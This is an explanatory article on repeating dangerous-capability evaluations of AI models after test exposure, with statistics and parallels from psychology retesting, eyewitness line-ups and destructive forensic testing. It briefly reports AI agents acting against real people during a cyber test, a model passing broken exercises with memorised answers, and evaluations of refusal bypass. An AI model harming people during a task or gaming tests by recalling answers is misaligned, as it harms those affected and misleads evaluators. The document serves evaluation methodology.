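# Repeating dangerous-capability evaluations on models that have already seen the test

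## What counts as repeating a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help a person cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or assisting biological weapons work. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes and outside firms test them too. They often repeat a test on the same model or on a later version of it. By the second run, the model may have encountered the questions, the answers or an account of the test in its training data or in something it looked up during the task. This contact, called exposure, makes the second score harder to interpret, because a higher score may mean that the model has become more capable or only that it has seen the answers.

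How much harder it is depends on the purpose of the second run and on how much scores change between runs when the model has not seen the test.

### What an evaluation consists of

The items of an evaluation are its individual questions or tasks, which can range from a multiple-choice question about a pathogen to a simulated company network. The model reaches the items through a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits of the test. In a coding test, the harness fetches the code, supplies the task, applies the model's change, runs the checks and produces the score (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). The score is usually the share of items passed.

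A score matters once someone compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has committed to act. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This definition sets no pass rate, so people at the company have to judge whether a set of scores meets it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

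*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation in which three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, how well they resisted persistent attempts to get round their refusals, and how usable their answers were once they complied.

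Companies and governments act on such results. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards. In the company's tests of attempts to extract forbidden cyber help, the model refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations after the Zero Energy result to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

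### Three questions for a second run

Evaluators may rerun a test to check whether the first result was correct. That result describes one model on one date under one set of conditions, so they need the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) and the original set-up. Such a rerun is a good way to find out whether the first result was luck, but it is poor at exposing mistakes in the set-up. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. More runs with the same router would have given the models the same advantage, so someone had to examine the network or the record of what the models did to find the fault.

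Or they may want to know whether the model can do the task now. The old score then matters little, and there is no reason to keep an old harness if a better one exists. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and noted that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human steering the model could all improve on them. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt or a longer time limit might have been enough.

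A third use is to find out whether the capability has changed between versions. The evaluator compares two scores, so everything except the model has to stay the same. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% in evading detection, against 51%. A more capable successor could not score higher than 100% on the same tasks, which limits the next comparison.

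### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for reruns, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes in the field's international vocabulary. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the same operators use the same procedure and measuring system, in the same operating conditions and the same place, on the same or similar objects within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

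The international standard ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, treats repeatability and reproducibility conditions as two extremes, which show the least and the most variation that a method produces. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* uses the term "intermediate precision" for the case between them, in which the procedure and place stay fixed over a long period but other things, such as calibrations and operators, may change.

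The conditions carry over to AI models roughly as follows.

| Repeatability condition | Counterpart in a model evaluation | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | The same checkpoint | A new version under the same product name |
| Same procedure | The same items, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules | Dropping or rewording items |
| Same operators | The same evaluators and graders, in the same roles | Replacing expert graders with a grading model |
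| Same measuring system | The same harness | New tools, or a repaired test network |
| Same operating conditions | The same time limits, internet access, randomness setting and safeguards | Switching internet access off |
| Same location | The same computers or hosting service | Moving to another provider |
| Short period | Runs close together | Months in which software and services change |

A strict repeat keeps the whole middle column fixed. A replication is a new study of the same claim in which the items, the evaluator or the set-up may differ. The next Zero Energy study will be a replication. Mathur reported in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test the models from starting positions outside and inside it. A lower success rate from outside would not contradict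 the first result, because the models would be attempting a harder task.

The row for operators is easy to overlook. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, explains in *repeatability condition of measurement* that when several people contribute to one measurement, they should contribute in the same way each time. Many AI evaluations now use another model as the grader. When Jin and colleagues compared their grading model with three human experts, its scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for resistance to pressure and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness, on a 100-point scale. It roughly preserved the experts' ordering, so Jin and colleagues use it only for ranking. An evaluator who used experts the first time and the grading model the second could see scores jump twenty points even if the model under test had not changed.

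Operating conditions also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If AISI first ran a test with open internet access and reruns it under these controls, the rerun is not a strict repeat.

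Changing the items can even reverse a conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Meta Llama model that was fine-tuned (given a short extra round of training) on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model complied less often than the original on one set of harmful requests and more often on another. Someone who had run only one set would have reported a clear change in safety, and its direction would have depended on the set they chose.

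The ISO standard does not fit AI testing perfectly. It covers only results on a continuous scale, which excludes a single pass or fail, although a pass rate over many attempts comes closer. It also assumes that "exactly the identical item is being measured", where "item" means the object under test, not a test question. A later version of the model does not meet that assumption, but a stored checkpoint meets it better than most physical samples do, because running it does not alter its weights.

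### Random variation between runs

Even a strict repeat rarely gives the same score. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and in a long task one early difference can change its later steps. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation in performance between such tasks from the variation between attempts at the same task.

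The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors either way. Take a model that passes 12 tasks out of 20. Its pass rate is 60%, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 points, and its margin is about 21 points. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 81%. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, this test would not have established which side of it the model was on. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 370 tasks.

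Comparing two runs is harder still, because both scores have error. If the first run gave 12 out of 20, a second run on 20 fresh tasks would need 18 passes for the gap to exceed its 95% margin of error. Distinguishing Irregular's one-point gap in evasion from chance would have taken roughly 19,000 independent attempts per model. Irregular correctly called the two scores essentially unchanged.

The formula breaks down when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its Zero Energy runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, so the formula gives a standard error of zero for both. But a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries. The twelve runs also took place on a single network, so they are good evidence of how reliably the model breaks into Zero Energy but very weak evidence of how its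 success would vary across companies' networks.

This difference between tasks and attempts affects every repeat. Suppose that a model always solves 12 of the 20 tasks and never solves the other 8. Each rerun on the same tasks will give exactly 60%, and the 21-point margin reflects only the choice of tasks. Now suppose that the model has a 60% chance on every task. The score will swing from run to run by the full amount in the formula. In general, p(1 − p) splits into two parts: B, the variance in difficulty between tasks, and W, the average variance between attempts at one task. If the evaluator runs each of the n tasks R times,

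standard error = √( (B + W/R) / n )

Extra runs reduce W but not B. When the second run uses the same tasks as the first, B drops out of the comparison because the hard tasks are equally hard both times. An evaluator checking whether an earlier result was luck therefore needs to allow only for W, while one assessing the capability in general has to allow for both.

On the code-writing benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), repetition could narrow the margins of error by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Treating repeated runs as new tasks misstated the uncertainty by a factor of about two, in either direction. It is not yet known whether this holds when models run with more randomness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that single-run scores for AI agents that repair software over many steps varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 recorded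 attempts, so an improvement of two or three points between versions could be due to chance alone.

Both evaluations also have to allow the same number of attempts per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes pass@1, the success rate on a first attempt, from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Many studies report only pass@1, too often from a single run. For dangerous capabilities, pass@k can be more relevant because an attacker may be able to try again. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the first report gives pass@1 and the second gives pass@10, the score can rise sharply even if the model hasn't changed.

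In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested repeatability directly by counting how often models complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. This measures willingness more than ability, but the problem of repetition is the same. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary instruction data for five passes, saving a checkpoint after each. They then ran all 440 requests five times on the original models and on the checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0.7. An automated grader judged the answers.

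Scores varied across the five runs, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Fraser and colleagues chart the range from lowest to highest without giving figures, but they judged it wide enough that a "lucky" or "unlucky" run could change a researcher's interpretation. In one case, the same model refused a request for racist abuse on one run and produced it on another.

They do give figures for a separate experiment, in which five models were fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random choices made in training). In the most extreme case, one seed produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82. With 440 requests, the simple formula gives a margin of about 4 points around a score in that range, so the nine-point gap probably reflects real differences between the models as well as luck. The gap therefore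 doesn't show how much scores would vary across five repeats on one model.

More runs will average out random variation of this kind, but not the effect of having seen the test. A model that has memorised the answers can give them on every run, so its scores will agree closely while overstating what it can do on tasks it has not seen. In ISO's terms, the measurement would be precise but not true. Zero Energy was a new network when AISI first ran it, but AISI has since published a technical report on how the models broke in, and a later model may have that report in its training data. If that model then solves Zero Energy faster, the gain could come from greater ability, luck, having seen the test, or a mix of these.

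## Tests of people and of evidence that cannot be done twice

An evaluator who doubts a first result can reload the model's stored checkpoint and repeat the test. Psychologists and criminal courts can rarely do the same, because people remember tests they have taken and analysis destroys some physical evidence. Both fields have had to work out how much weight to give a second measurement, and what to do when only one is possible.

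### People who learn from the test

Job applicants and students who retake a cognitive ability test score higher, on average, the second time. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, pooled 50 studies with 107 samples and 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that is about four points, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Gains were larger when the second test had identical questions and when people received coaching.

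*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) gathered 174 samples with 153,185 people and followed scores through up to four sittings. The gains were of similar size, and scores stopped rising after the third sitting. The effect also appears when a job is at stake. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law-enforcement posts who retook identical tests, and scores rose at both the second and third sittings. Some of that rise would probably have happened without any learning, because applicants who retake a selection test have often failed it, and a low score is partly bad luck.

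The most detailed figures are for tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) combined 68 studies of healthy people aged roughly 12 to 70.

| Sitting | Average gain over the first sitting, in standard deviations | The same gain in IQ points | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.28 | 4.3 | 95 |
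| Third | 0.51 | 7.7 | 29 |
| Fourth | 0.81 | 12.1 | 16 |

Beyond the fourth sitting, the researchers could no longer distinguish the extra gain from zero. The later rows rest on far fewer samples, so the 12-point figure is much less certain than the four-point figure. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations for an immediate retest and shrank by about 0.005 for each week of delay. If that decline were steady, the gain would reach zero after about 64 weeks, but earlier research put the necessary wait anywhere between two and thirteen years.

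When people score higher on a retest, the second score may be less valid than the first, equally valid or more valid, depending on why it rose. Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, sets out the usual explanations. Taking the test may have improved the ability itself, in which case the second score is as valid as the first. People may instead have memorised answers or learned tricks that work only on this test, which makes the second score less valid. Or unfamiliar material may have held them back the first time, which makes the second score more valid.

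Fehringer gave 141 people a test of spatial thinking with six levels of difficulty. No item appeared twice, but all the items at one level required the same strategy. Accuracy still rose between the start and the end of a level, and eye-tracking showed that people learned to look at the parts of the figure that mattered. So people can improve with practice on one type of question even when no question is repeated.

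There is evidence for more than one of these explanations. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad found in 2007 that second-sitting scores on a cognitive ability test depended less on general intelligence and more on memory than first-sitting scores did, which suggests that people had memorised items. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* reports more mixed results. People who retook a selection test gained half a standard deviation on its cognitive part and a third of a standard deviation on its knowledge part. The second knowledge score was more valid than the first, perhaps because people who fail a knowledge test then study. But among people with the same score, those who earned it at the first attempt later did better academically than those who needed two, so an admissions office that treats the scores as equal will overrate the people who retook the test.

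The obvious remedy is an alternate form, a second test with different questions of equal difficulty. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) reports that average gains from retesting in earlier meta-analyses ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations. Both figures come from Kulik, Kulik and Bangert's 1984 meta-analysis, which found a gain of 0.42 with identical forms and 0.23 with alternate ones. On those figures, new questions removed a little under half of the gain.

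In the working memory tests, alternate forms removed almost none of the gain. It was 0.32 with identical forms and 0.30 with alternate ones, a difference well within chance. Many of the alternate forms probably reused the same digits or letters in a new order. In an N-back test, for example, a person watches a stream of letters and reports when the current one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. Such a test has few answers worth memorising, so changing the order makes little difference. The comparison is also rough, because nearly half of the results had no record of which kind of form the researchers used, and some kinds of test mostly used one kind of form. Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, point out that the competing explanations predict different benefits from alternate forms. A new form can remove the advantage of remembering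 an answer, but much less of the advantage of knowing how the test works, and the same limit applies to new items for an AI model.

These gains matter most when the researcher is looking for a change over time. Studies of ageing test the same people every few years. If someone's memory declines by 0.3 standard deviations between two tests and practice adds 0.3, the scores show no decline. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, note that researchers on ageing often ignored the problem because they assumed it was small or short-lived. They also describe a common finding that better-educated people decline less. Researchers may read this as a sign that education protects the brain, but the scores would look the same if better-educated people merely gained more from practice.

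### The Solomon four-group design

To separate a real change from the effect of the first test, a researcher needs some people who never took the first test. In 1949 the American psychologist Richard Solomon proposed dividing people at random into four groups, two of which take the first test. One group from each pair, tested and untested, then receives the treatment under study, and everyone takes the final test.

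Suppose that the treatment is a course in reasoning and that the average scores come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Group | First test | Course | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Yes | 64 |
| B | 50 | No | 54 |
| C | Not taken | Yes | 57 |
| D | Not taken | No | 50 |

Neither group B nor group D took the course, so the difference between them is the effect of the first test, 54 − 50 = 4 points. Neither group C nor group D took the first test, so the difference between them is the effect of the course, 57 − 50 = 7 points. If the two effects added up, group A would average 50 + 4 + 7 = 61. It averages 64, and the extra 3 points come from combining the test with the course. Perhaps people learned from the first test which parts of the course to focus on. Psychologists call this pretest sensitisation.

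A researcher who had only group A would credit the course with 14 points, twice its effect on people who had not taken the test beforehand. Adding group B as an ordinary control group lowers the estimate to 10 points, which is still 3 too high, and the researcher would need groups C and D to detect that error.

The price is a large sample. The combined effect is A − B − C + D, and since each of the four averages has its own error,

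standard error = 2σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores and n is the number of people in each group. With a standard deviation of 15 and 100 people per group, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way, and the 3-point effect disappears in it. For the margin to shrink to 3 points, the study would need about 385 people per group, or some 1,540 in all.

The design can also estimate only how much a first test raises scores on average across a population, not how much it raised one person's score, because nobody can observe how that person would have scored without the first test. AI developers can come closer, since they can train copies of one checkpoint with and without the test in the data. A criminal court usually has to judge one person, who may be the only witness.

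### Testing a witness's memory

In a line-up, the police show a witness the suspect among several fillers, people whom they know to be innocent. The witness picks someone or says that the culprit isn't there. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett, 2021) argues that even if the answer is hesitant, the police should not try again later with a better photograph or a live line-up, and the courts should not ask the witness again, because only the first test measures the memory of the crime alone.

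The Association for Psychological Science explains their reasoning in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*. The witness compares each face in the line-up with the face she remembers from the crime, and the strongest match becomes the candidate. But comparing the faces closely also helps her memorise them, so she leaves with a detailed memory of every face she saw, including the suspect's. When she sees him again, his face is more familiar than it was the first time, even if he is innocent and even if she rejected him. She may no longer be able to tell whether she knows his face from the crime or from the line-up, and may decide it was from the crime.

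A witness's confidence becomes unreliable in the same way. At a well-run first test, a confident witness is more likely to be right than a hesitant one. By the time of a trial, the witness may have seen the defendant in several line-ups and in the news, and her confidence reflects that exposure too. Neither she nor the jurors can tell how much of it comes from her original memory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*, Wixted says that "the first test is the most reliable test" and that nobody can decontaminate a memory afterwards.

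Part of the evidence comes from wrongful convictions. By 2020 the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to clear innocent prisoners, had counted 375 people exonerated by DNA evidence, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 262 of the convictions. Garrett examined 161 of these eyewitness cases. In almost 57% of them, a witness who was certain at trial recalled that her first answer had been much weaker. In 64 cases the witness had first picked someone else or no one, in 34 she had been unsure, and in 15 she had not seen the culprit's face (some cases are counted more than once). Because all of these convictions were wrongful, they cannot be used to estimate how often a second identification is mistaken in general. They do show that the first answer often contained a warning that the confident testimony at trial left out.

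Wixted and colleagues give most attention to the case of Charles Don Flores. In January 1998 a woman near Dallas saw two men enter the house of her neighbour, Elizabeth Black, who was later found shot dead. She told the police that one of them was a white man with shoulder-length hair, and after hypnosis meant to calm her, she helped an artist draw such a man. The police then showed her a photo line-up of Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, and five similar-looking men. She picked none of them. At the trial in 1999 she confidently identified Flores, and he was still on death row when the paper appeared. Wixted reads her evidence as pointing towards innocence. The case cannot show how much the line-up contributed to her change of mind, because she had been hypnotised before it and Flores was sitting in the defendant's chair when she identified him.

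Experiments isolate the effect better. Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019), in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, review studies in which only one face appeared in both line-ups. In all of them, witnesses were biased towards that face the second time. In one, by Hinz and Pezdek, 76% of witnesses picked the guilty man out of a line-up of new faces, but only 42% did so when the line-up also included an innocent man they had seen in an earlier one. Familiarity is one possible cause, but a witness may also infer from the repeated face that the police suspect that person, or may stick to an earlier choice to look consistent.

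Lin and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by repeating the whole line-up, so that every face would be equally familiar. In two experiments, 591 and 883 people watched a 23-second video of a man stealing a laptop and saw the same six faces twice, one to five days apart. The share who picked someone rose from 59% to 71% in the first experiment and from 67% to 79% in the second, but the share who picked the thief did not rise. When the thief was absent, about two thirds of those who had picked an innocent man in the first line-up picked him again.

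Their results on confidence, however, count against the strict rule. People were slightly less confident the second time, and those who were highly confident were highly accurate in both line-ups. But nobody told these witnesses whether they had chosen well, the second line-up showed all the same faces, and it came within days. A real witness may wait a year and then face a single defendant, so the experiment does little to weaken the case against courtroom identification.

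There is also an argument for testing more. *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces* reports that most people were right on some line-ups but not consistently across six. Because one answer can be right by luck, the paper proposes using several line-ups to find out how well a witness knows a face. One line-up is certainly a weak test. *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* puts average accuracy for six-person line-ups at around 50%, where guessing among the seven possible answers would give 14%. But a witness can also be consistent because she remembers her previous answer, as Lin and colleagues' mistaken witnesses were. More line-ups would help only if police could rule that out, which is harder when they show the suspect's face again.

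*Identification Performance During Quarantine by COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that police in parts of Latin America still use repeated line-ups. *European exonerations* cites a more recent argument by Mickes and Wixted, who put less of the blame for wrongful convictions on memory itself and more on the justice system's failure to preserve the witness's first response.

### When an innocent suspect knows the answers

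The concealed information test is related to the lie detector test, but it is designed to detect recognition rather than lies. The examiner asks multiple-choice questions about details that only the police and the culprit should know, such as whether the thief took a ring, a watch, a camera, a laptop or a coat. Sensors record how much the suspect sweats at each option. Someone who knows it was the watch tends to react most strongly to that option, whatever he says aloud, while an innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to the others.

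Because of this, the examiner can calculate the risk of a false alarm. With five options, an innocent person reacts most strongly to the correct one about a fifth of the time. If the test has six questions and the examiner counts four or more hits as a sign of guilty knowledge, an innocent person has about a 1.7% chance of failing.

The calculation assumes that the innocent person does not know the answers. If he has learned three of the six details from a newspaper or from careless questions in a police interview, and reacts to those three every time, he needs only one chance hit among the other three questions to fail. His risk of failing is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If he has learned four details, he fails every time. The sensors work as well as before, but a strong reaction no longer distinguishes the culprit from an innocent person who has learned the details. Similarly, when a model that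 may have read the test answers correctly, an evaluator can't be sure whether it has the capability or remembers the answer.

Police forces that use the test, above all in Japan, therefore choose the details early and keep them out of the press. Examiners also ask suspects beforehand what they have heard about the crime, so that they can drop questions about details that have leaked. Dropping questions shortens the test, and a crime has a limited number of details to ask about. This screening also depends on the suspect's account of what he has heard. An innocent suspect has every reason to be open, but he may have forgotten where he learned a detail. Examiners cannot restore the test for a crime once its details are public.

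Researchers have also tried a version of the test on eyewitnesses, hoping that their reaction times would reveal which face they recognised. The test did not work with cooperative witnesses, according to *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures*.

### Samples that the analysis uses up

A forensic laboratory testing a bloodstain extracts the DNA and copies selected stretches of it until there is enough to read. This step, called amplification, uses up the part of the extract that goes into it. With a large stain that hardly matters, because the laboratory can keep the rest. The US National Research Council recommended in 1996 that laboratories divide samples as early as possible and store the unused part separately. It also recommended that any further test be done by people who had no part in the first one, preferably in a different laboratory.

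When a stain is very small, keeping part of it back makes the first analysis worse. Suppose a trace contains DNA from nine cells and the laboratory divides the extract into three. A person usually inherits two different variants at each site, one from each parent, so the whole extract holds nine copies of each variant and each third holds three on average. The chance that a particular variant is missing from a particular third is (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%. The standard American profile covers 20 sites and therefore up to 40 variants, so the chance that a third lacks at least one of the 40 is about 65%. The retained part will be just as incomplete. A laboratory may reasonably decide to use the whole extract in a single analysis, but then nobody can repeat the analysis to check it.

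Article 360 of Italy's Code of Criminal Procedure sets out a procedure for technical examinations of people, objects or places whose condition is liable to change. An implementing rule extends it to examinations that alter the object so that nobody can repeat them. The prosecutor must tell the suspect, the victim and their lawyers when and where the expert will receive the assignment, and that they may appoint their own experts. Those experts and lawyers may attend, take part in the examination and put objections on the record.

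A suspect who does not trust the prosecutor's expert can announce a request for an *incidente probatorio*, a pre-trial hearing at which a judge takes the evidence. The prosecutor must then hold off unless the examination is urgent. If the prosecutor goes ahead without that urgency, the trial court cannot use the results. Italian trial judges do not normally see the prosecution's investigation file, but the records of unrepeatable acts, including those of a properly conducted examination, go straight into the trial file.

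The procedure gives the defence a chance to correct the only test while it is happening. This does little for someone who becomes a suspect after the sample has gone, because the prosecutor had no reason to notify him. Having experts present also doesn't make a single result as reliable as a repeated one. In 2015, Italy's Court of Cassation explained why it had acquitted Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito of the murder of Meredith Kercher. One of its concerns was a trace of DNA on a kitchen knife that had been too small to amplify a second time, and the court declined to treat the result as proof.

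American law gives the defence less protection when material is lost. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, and the semen on it had degraded. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith, and Larry Youngblood's conviction stood. In 2000, a newer DNA method cleared him using other material kept from the case. A 1980s laboratory could not have got that result from the same sample, which is a reason to keep material even when no one yet knows what a further test would add.

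### Destructive tests in industry

Laboratories routinely measure the strength of steel by pulling a specimen until it breaks, so they cannot test the same specimen again to check the reading. Instead, they cut several specimens side by side from one plate, break them under the same conditions and attribute the spread in the results to the test. Metrologists' definition of repeatability allows this because it covers measurements on the same "or similar" objects.

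That spread has two sources:

observed variance = variance of the test + variance between specimens

Suppose an engineer tests ten specimens and their measured strengths have a standard deviation of 12 megapascals. If the specimens were identical, all of that variation came from the test. If their real strengths varied with a standard deviation of 9, the test's error has a standard deviation of only √(144 − 81), or about 8. The engineer cannot tell from the results which is true. Setting aside the uncertainty from having only ten specimens, 12 is an upper limit on the test's error, and the more the specimens differ, the more it overstates that error.

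Comparing two operators or laboratories is harder. In an ordinary study, everyone measures the same objects, so differences between the objects cancel out. When the test destroys the objects, each operator gets a different set, so a gap between two operators may only mean that one had stronger steel. Engineers deal with this by assigning neighbouring specimens to operators at random.

Some industries go further and buy specimens with a known value. In a Charpy test, a pendulum breaks a notched metal bar, and the machine records the energy that the bar absorbed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology breaks a sample of bars from a production lot on its own reference machines, certifies the average and supplies the remaining bars to laboratories. A laboratory breaks a set of these bars, and its average must fall within 5% or 1.4 joules of the certified value, whichever is larger.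 Nobody has measured the bars in that set before, so the reliability of the certified value depends on the evidence that the lot is uniform. The institute breaks many bars to gather that evidence before it sells any.

### What the remedies require

Giving priority to the first test requires a record made at the time. A witness's later memory of how sure she was cannot replace that record, because later events change that memory too. *European exonerations* lists failing to record a witness's confidence immediately among the factors that raise the risk of false identification, along with line-ups run by an officer who knows which person is the suspect. Stored records of a model's first run serve the same purpose as a written record of the witness's confidence. But giving priority to the first test does not correct its flaws. If the line-up was suggestive, even the best available measurement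 is poor, and a court may have to decide the case without it.

Alternate forms are easiest to make when the ability is general and the questions are interchangeable. An examiner can write a hundred new reasoning problems, but a suspect has only one face, so showing a witness a new photograph of him still repeats the test. Where alternate forms exist, someone has to try both on comparable people to show that they are equally hard. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty will be mistaken for a change in ability.

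Outside observers have to be present before the test begins. In *United States v. Wade* (1967), the Supreme Court gave defendants the right to have a lawyer at line-ups held after indictment, partly because the defence can seldom reconstruct at trial what happened at the line-up. Six years later, in *United States v. Ash*, it declined to extend that right to sessions where witnesses are shown photographs, which American police now use far more often than live line-ups.

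Retesting retained samples requires enough material. DNA extracts run out, and steel specimens have to match each other. A model checkpoint has neither problem, but it helps only if the developer kept it and lets the evaluator use it.

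## How a test reaches a model

Taking a test doesn't change a language model's weights, so the model doesn't remember the test afterward as a person would. During a run, the model works from its context, which consists of the task text and everything the model has written and its tools have returned so far. The harness normally discards this context when the run ends and starts the next run with the same weights and a new context, so a checkpoint doesn't get better at a test by repeating it in this way.

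An earlier test can affect a later score through the model's weights or its context. A developer may train a new model on the questions or on someone's account of them. A later run may also load that material into the context from a website or a saved file. Reloading an old checkpoint undoes anything that later training added, but a checkpoint that can search the web may still find answers posted after it was trained. Cutting off web access prevents that search but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

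*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts contamination by whether it happens in pre-training (the first, broad round of training on text), in fine-tuning, or after deployment. A test that stays in use for several years can reach models at all three stages.

### Publication

Most pre-training text comes from the web. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public web pages up to May 2025, on data from other firms, contractors and consenting users, and on data it generated itself. Its crawler, the program that downloads the pages, does not enter sites that require a password or a login. An evaluator can therefore keep a test away from this crawler by putting it behind a login, as long as nobody copies it to an open page.

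Sometimes the answers are public before the test exists. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* presents the test partly as a way to track emerging cyber risks. The test's 120 flaws come from 40 audits, mostly public contests held in 2024 and 2025.

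OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, compared those dates with the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their knowledge of the world ends. The cutoff was May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so all three had probably trained on some of the reports that describe the flaws. EVMbench switches off web access so that a model can't look up a report during the test, but the model may still have learned about the flaws from reports in its training data. OpenZeppelin says this makes the test a poorer measure of the ability to find new flaws, though it does not claim that such a model will spot each flaw immediately.

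BlockSec, another blockchain security firm, instead ran agents on 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, and none of the agents exploited a contract, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*. Memorised audit reports would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks, and real attacks may well be harder than a curated benchmark. The result therefore does not show how much earlier exposure had helped.

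A test that uses only recent items can still have errors in its answer key. OpenZeppelin reviewed the EVMbench audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have memorised, and judged at least four of the flaws labelled severe to be invalid. A model that analysed the code correctly would lose points on these items, and a future model trained on the audit reports could gain points by repeating their errors.

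More direct evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, which are widely used in cyber evaluations and require the model to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a finding by the research organisation Transluce that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken exercises by giving answers it had memorised.

### Canary strings

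A canary string is a unique run of characters that a test's designers put in its files so that developers can recognise those files and leave them out of training. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, includes one in every task. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that a developer who had never heard of a new benchmark would still filter it out. The string also allows a check after training, because a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly seen a text containing it.

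A canary string keeps a test out of training data only if it stays with the text and developers filter for it. EVMbench includes a canary in its scripts and hints, which may keep those files out of future models' training data. But the audit reports were online without the canary long before, so a later developer can train on them even if its filter removes every file that contains the string.

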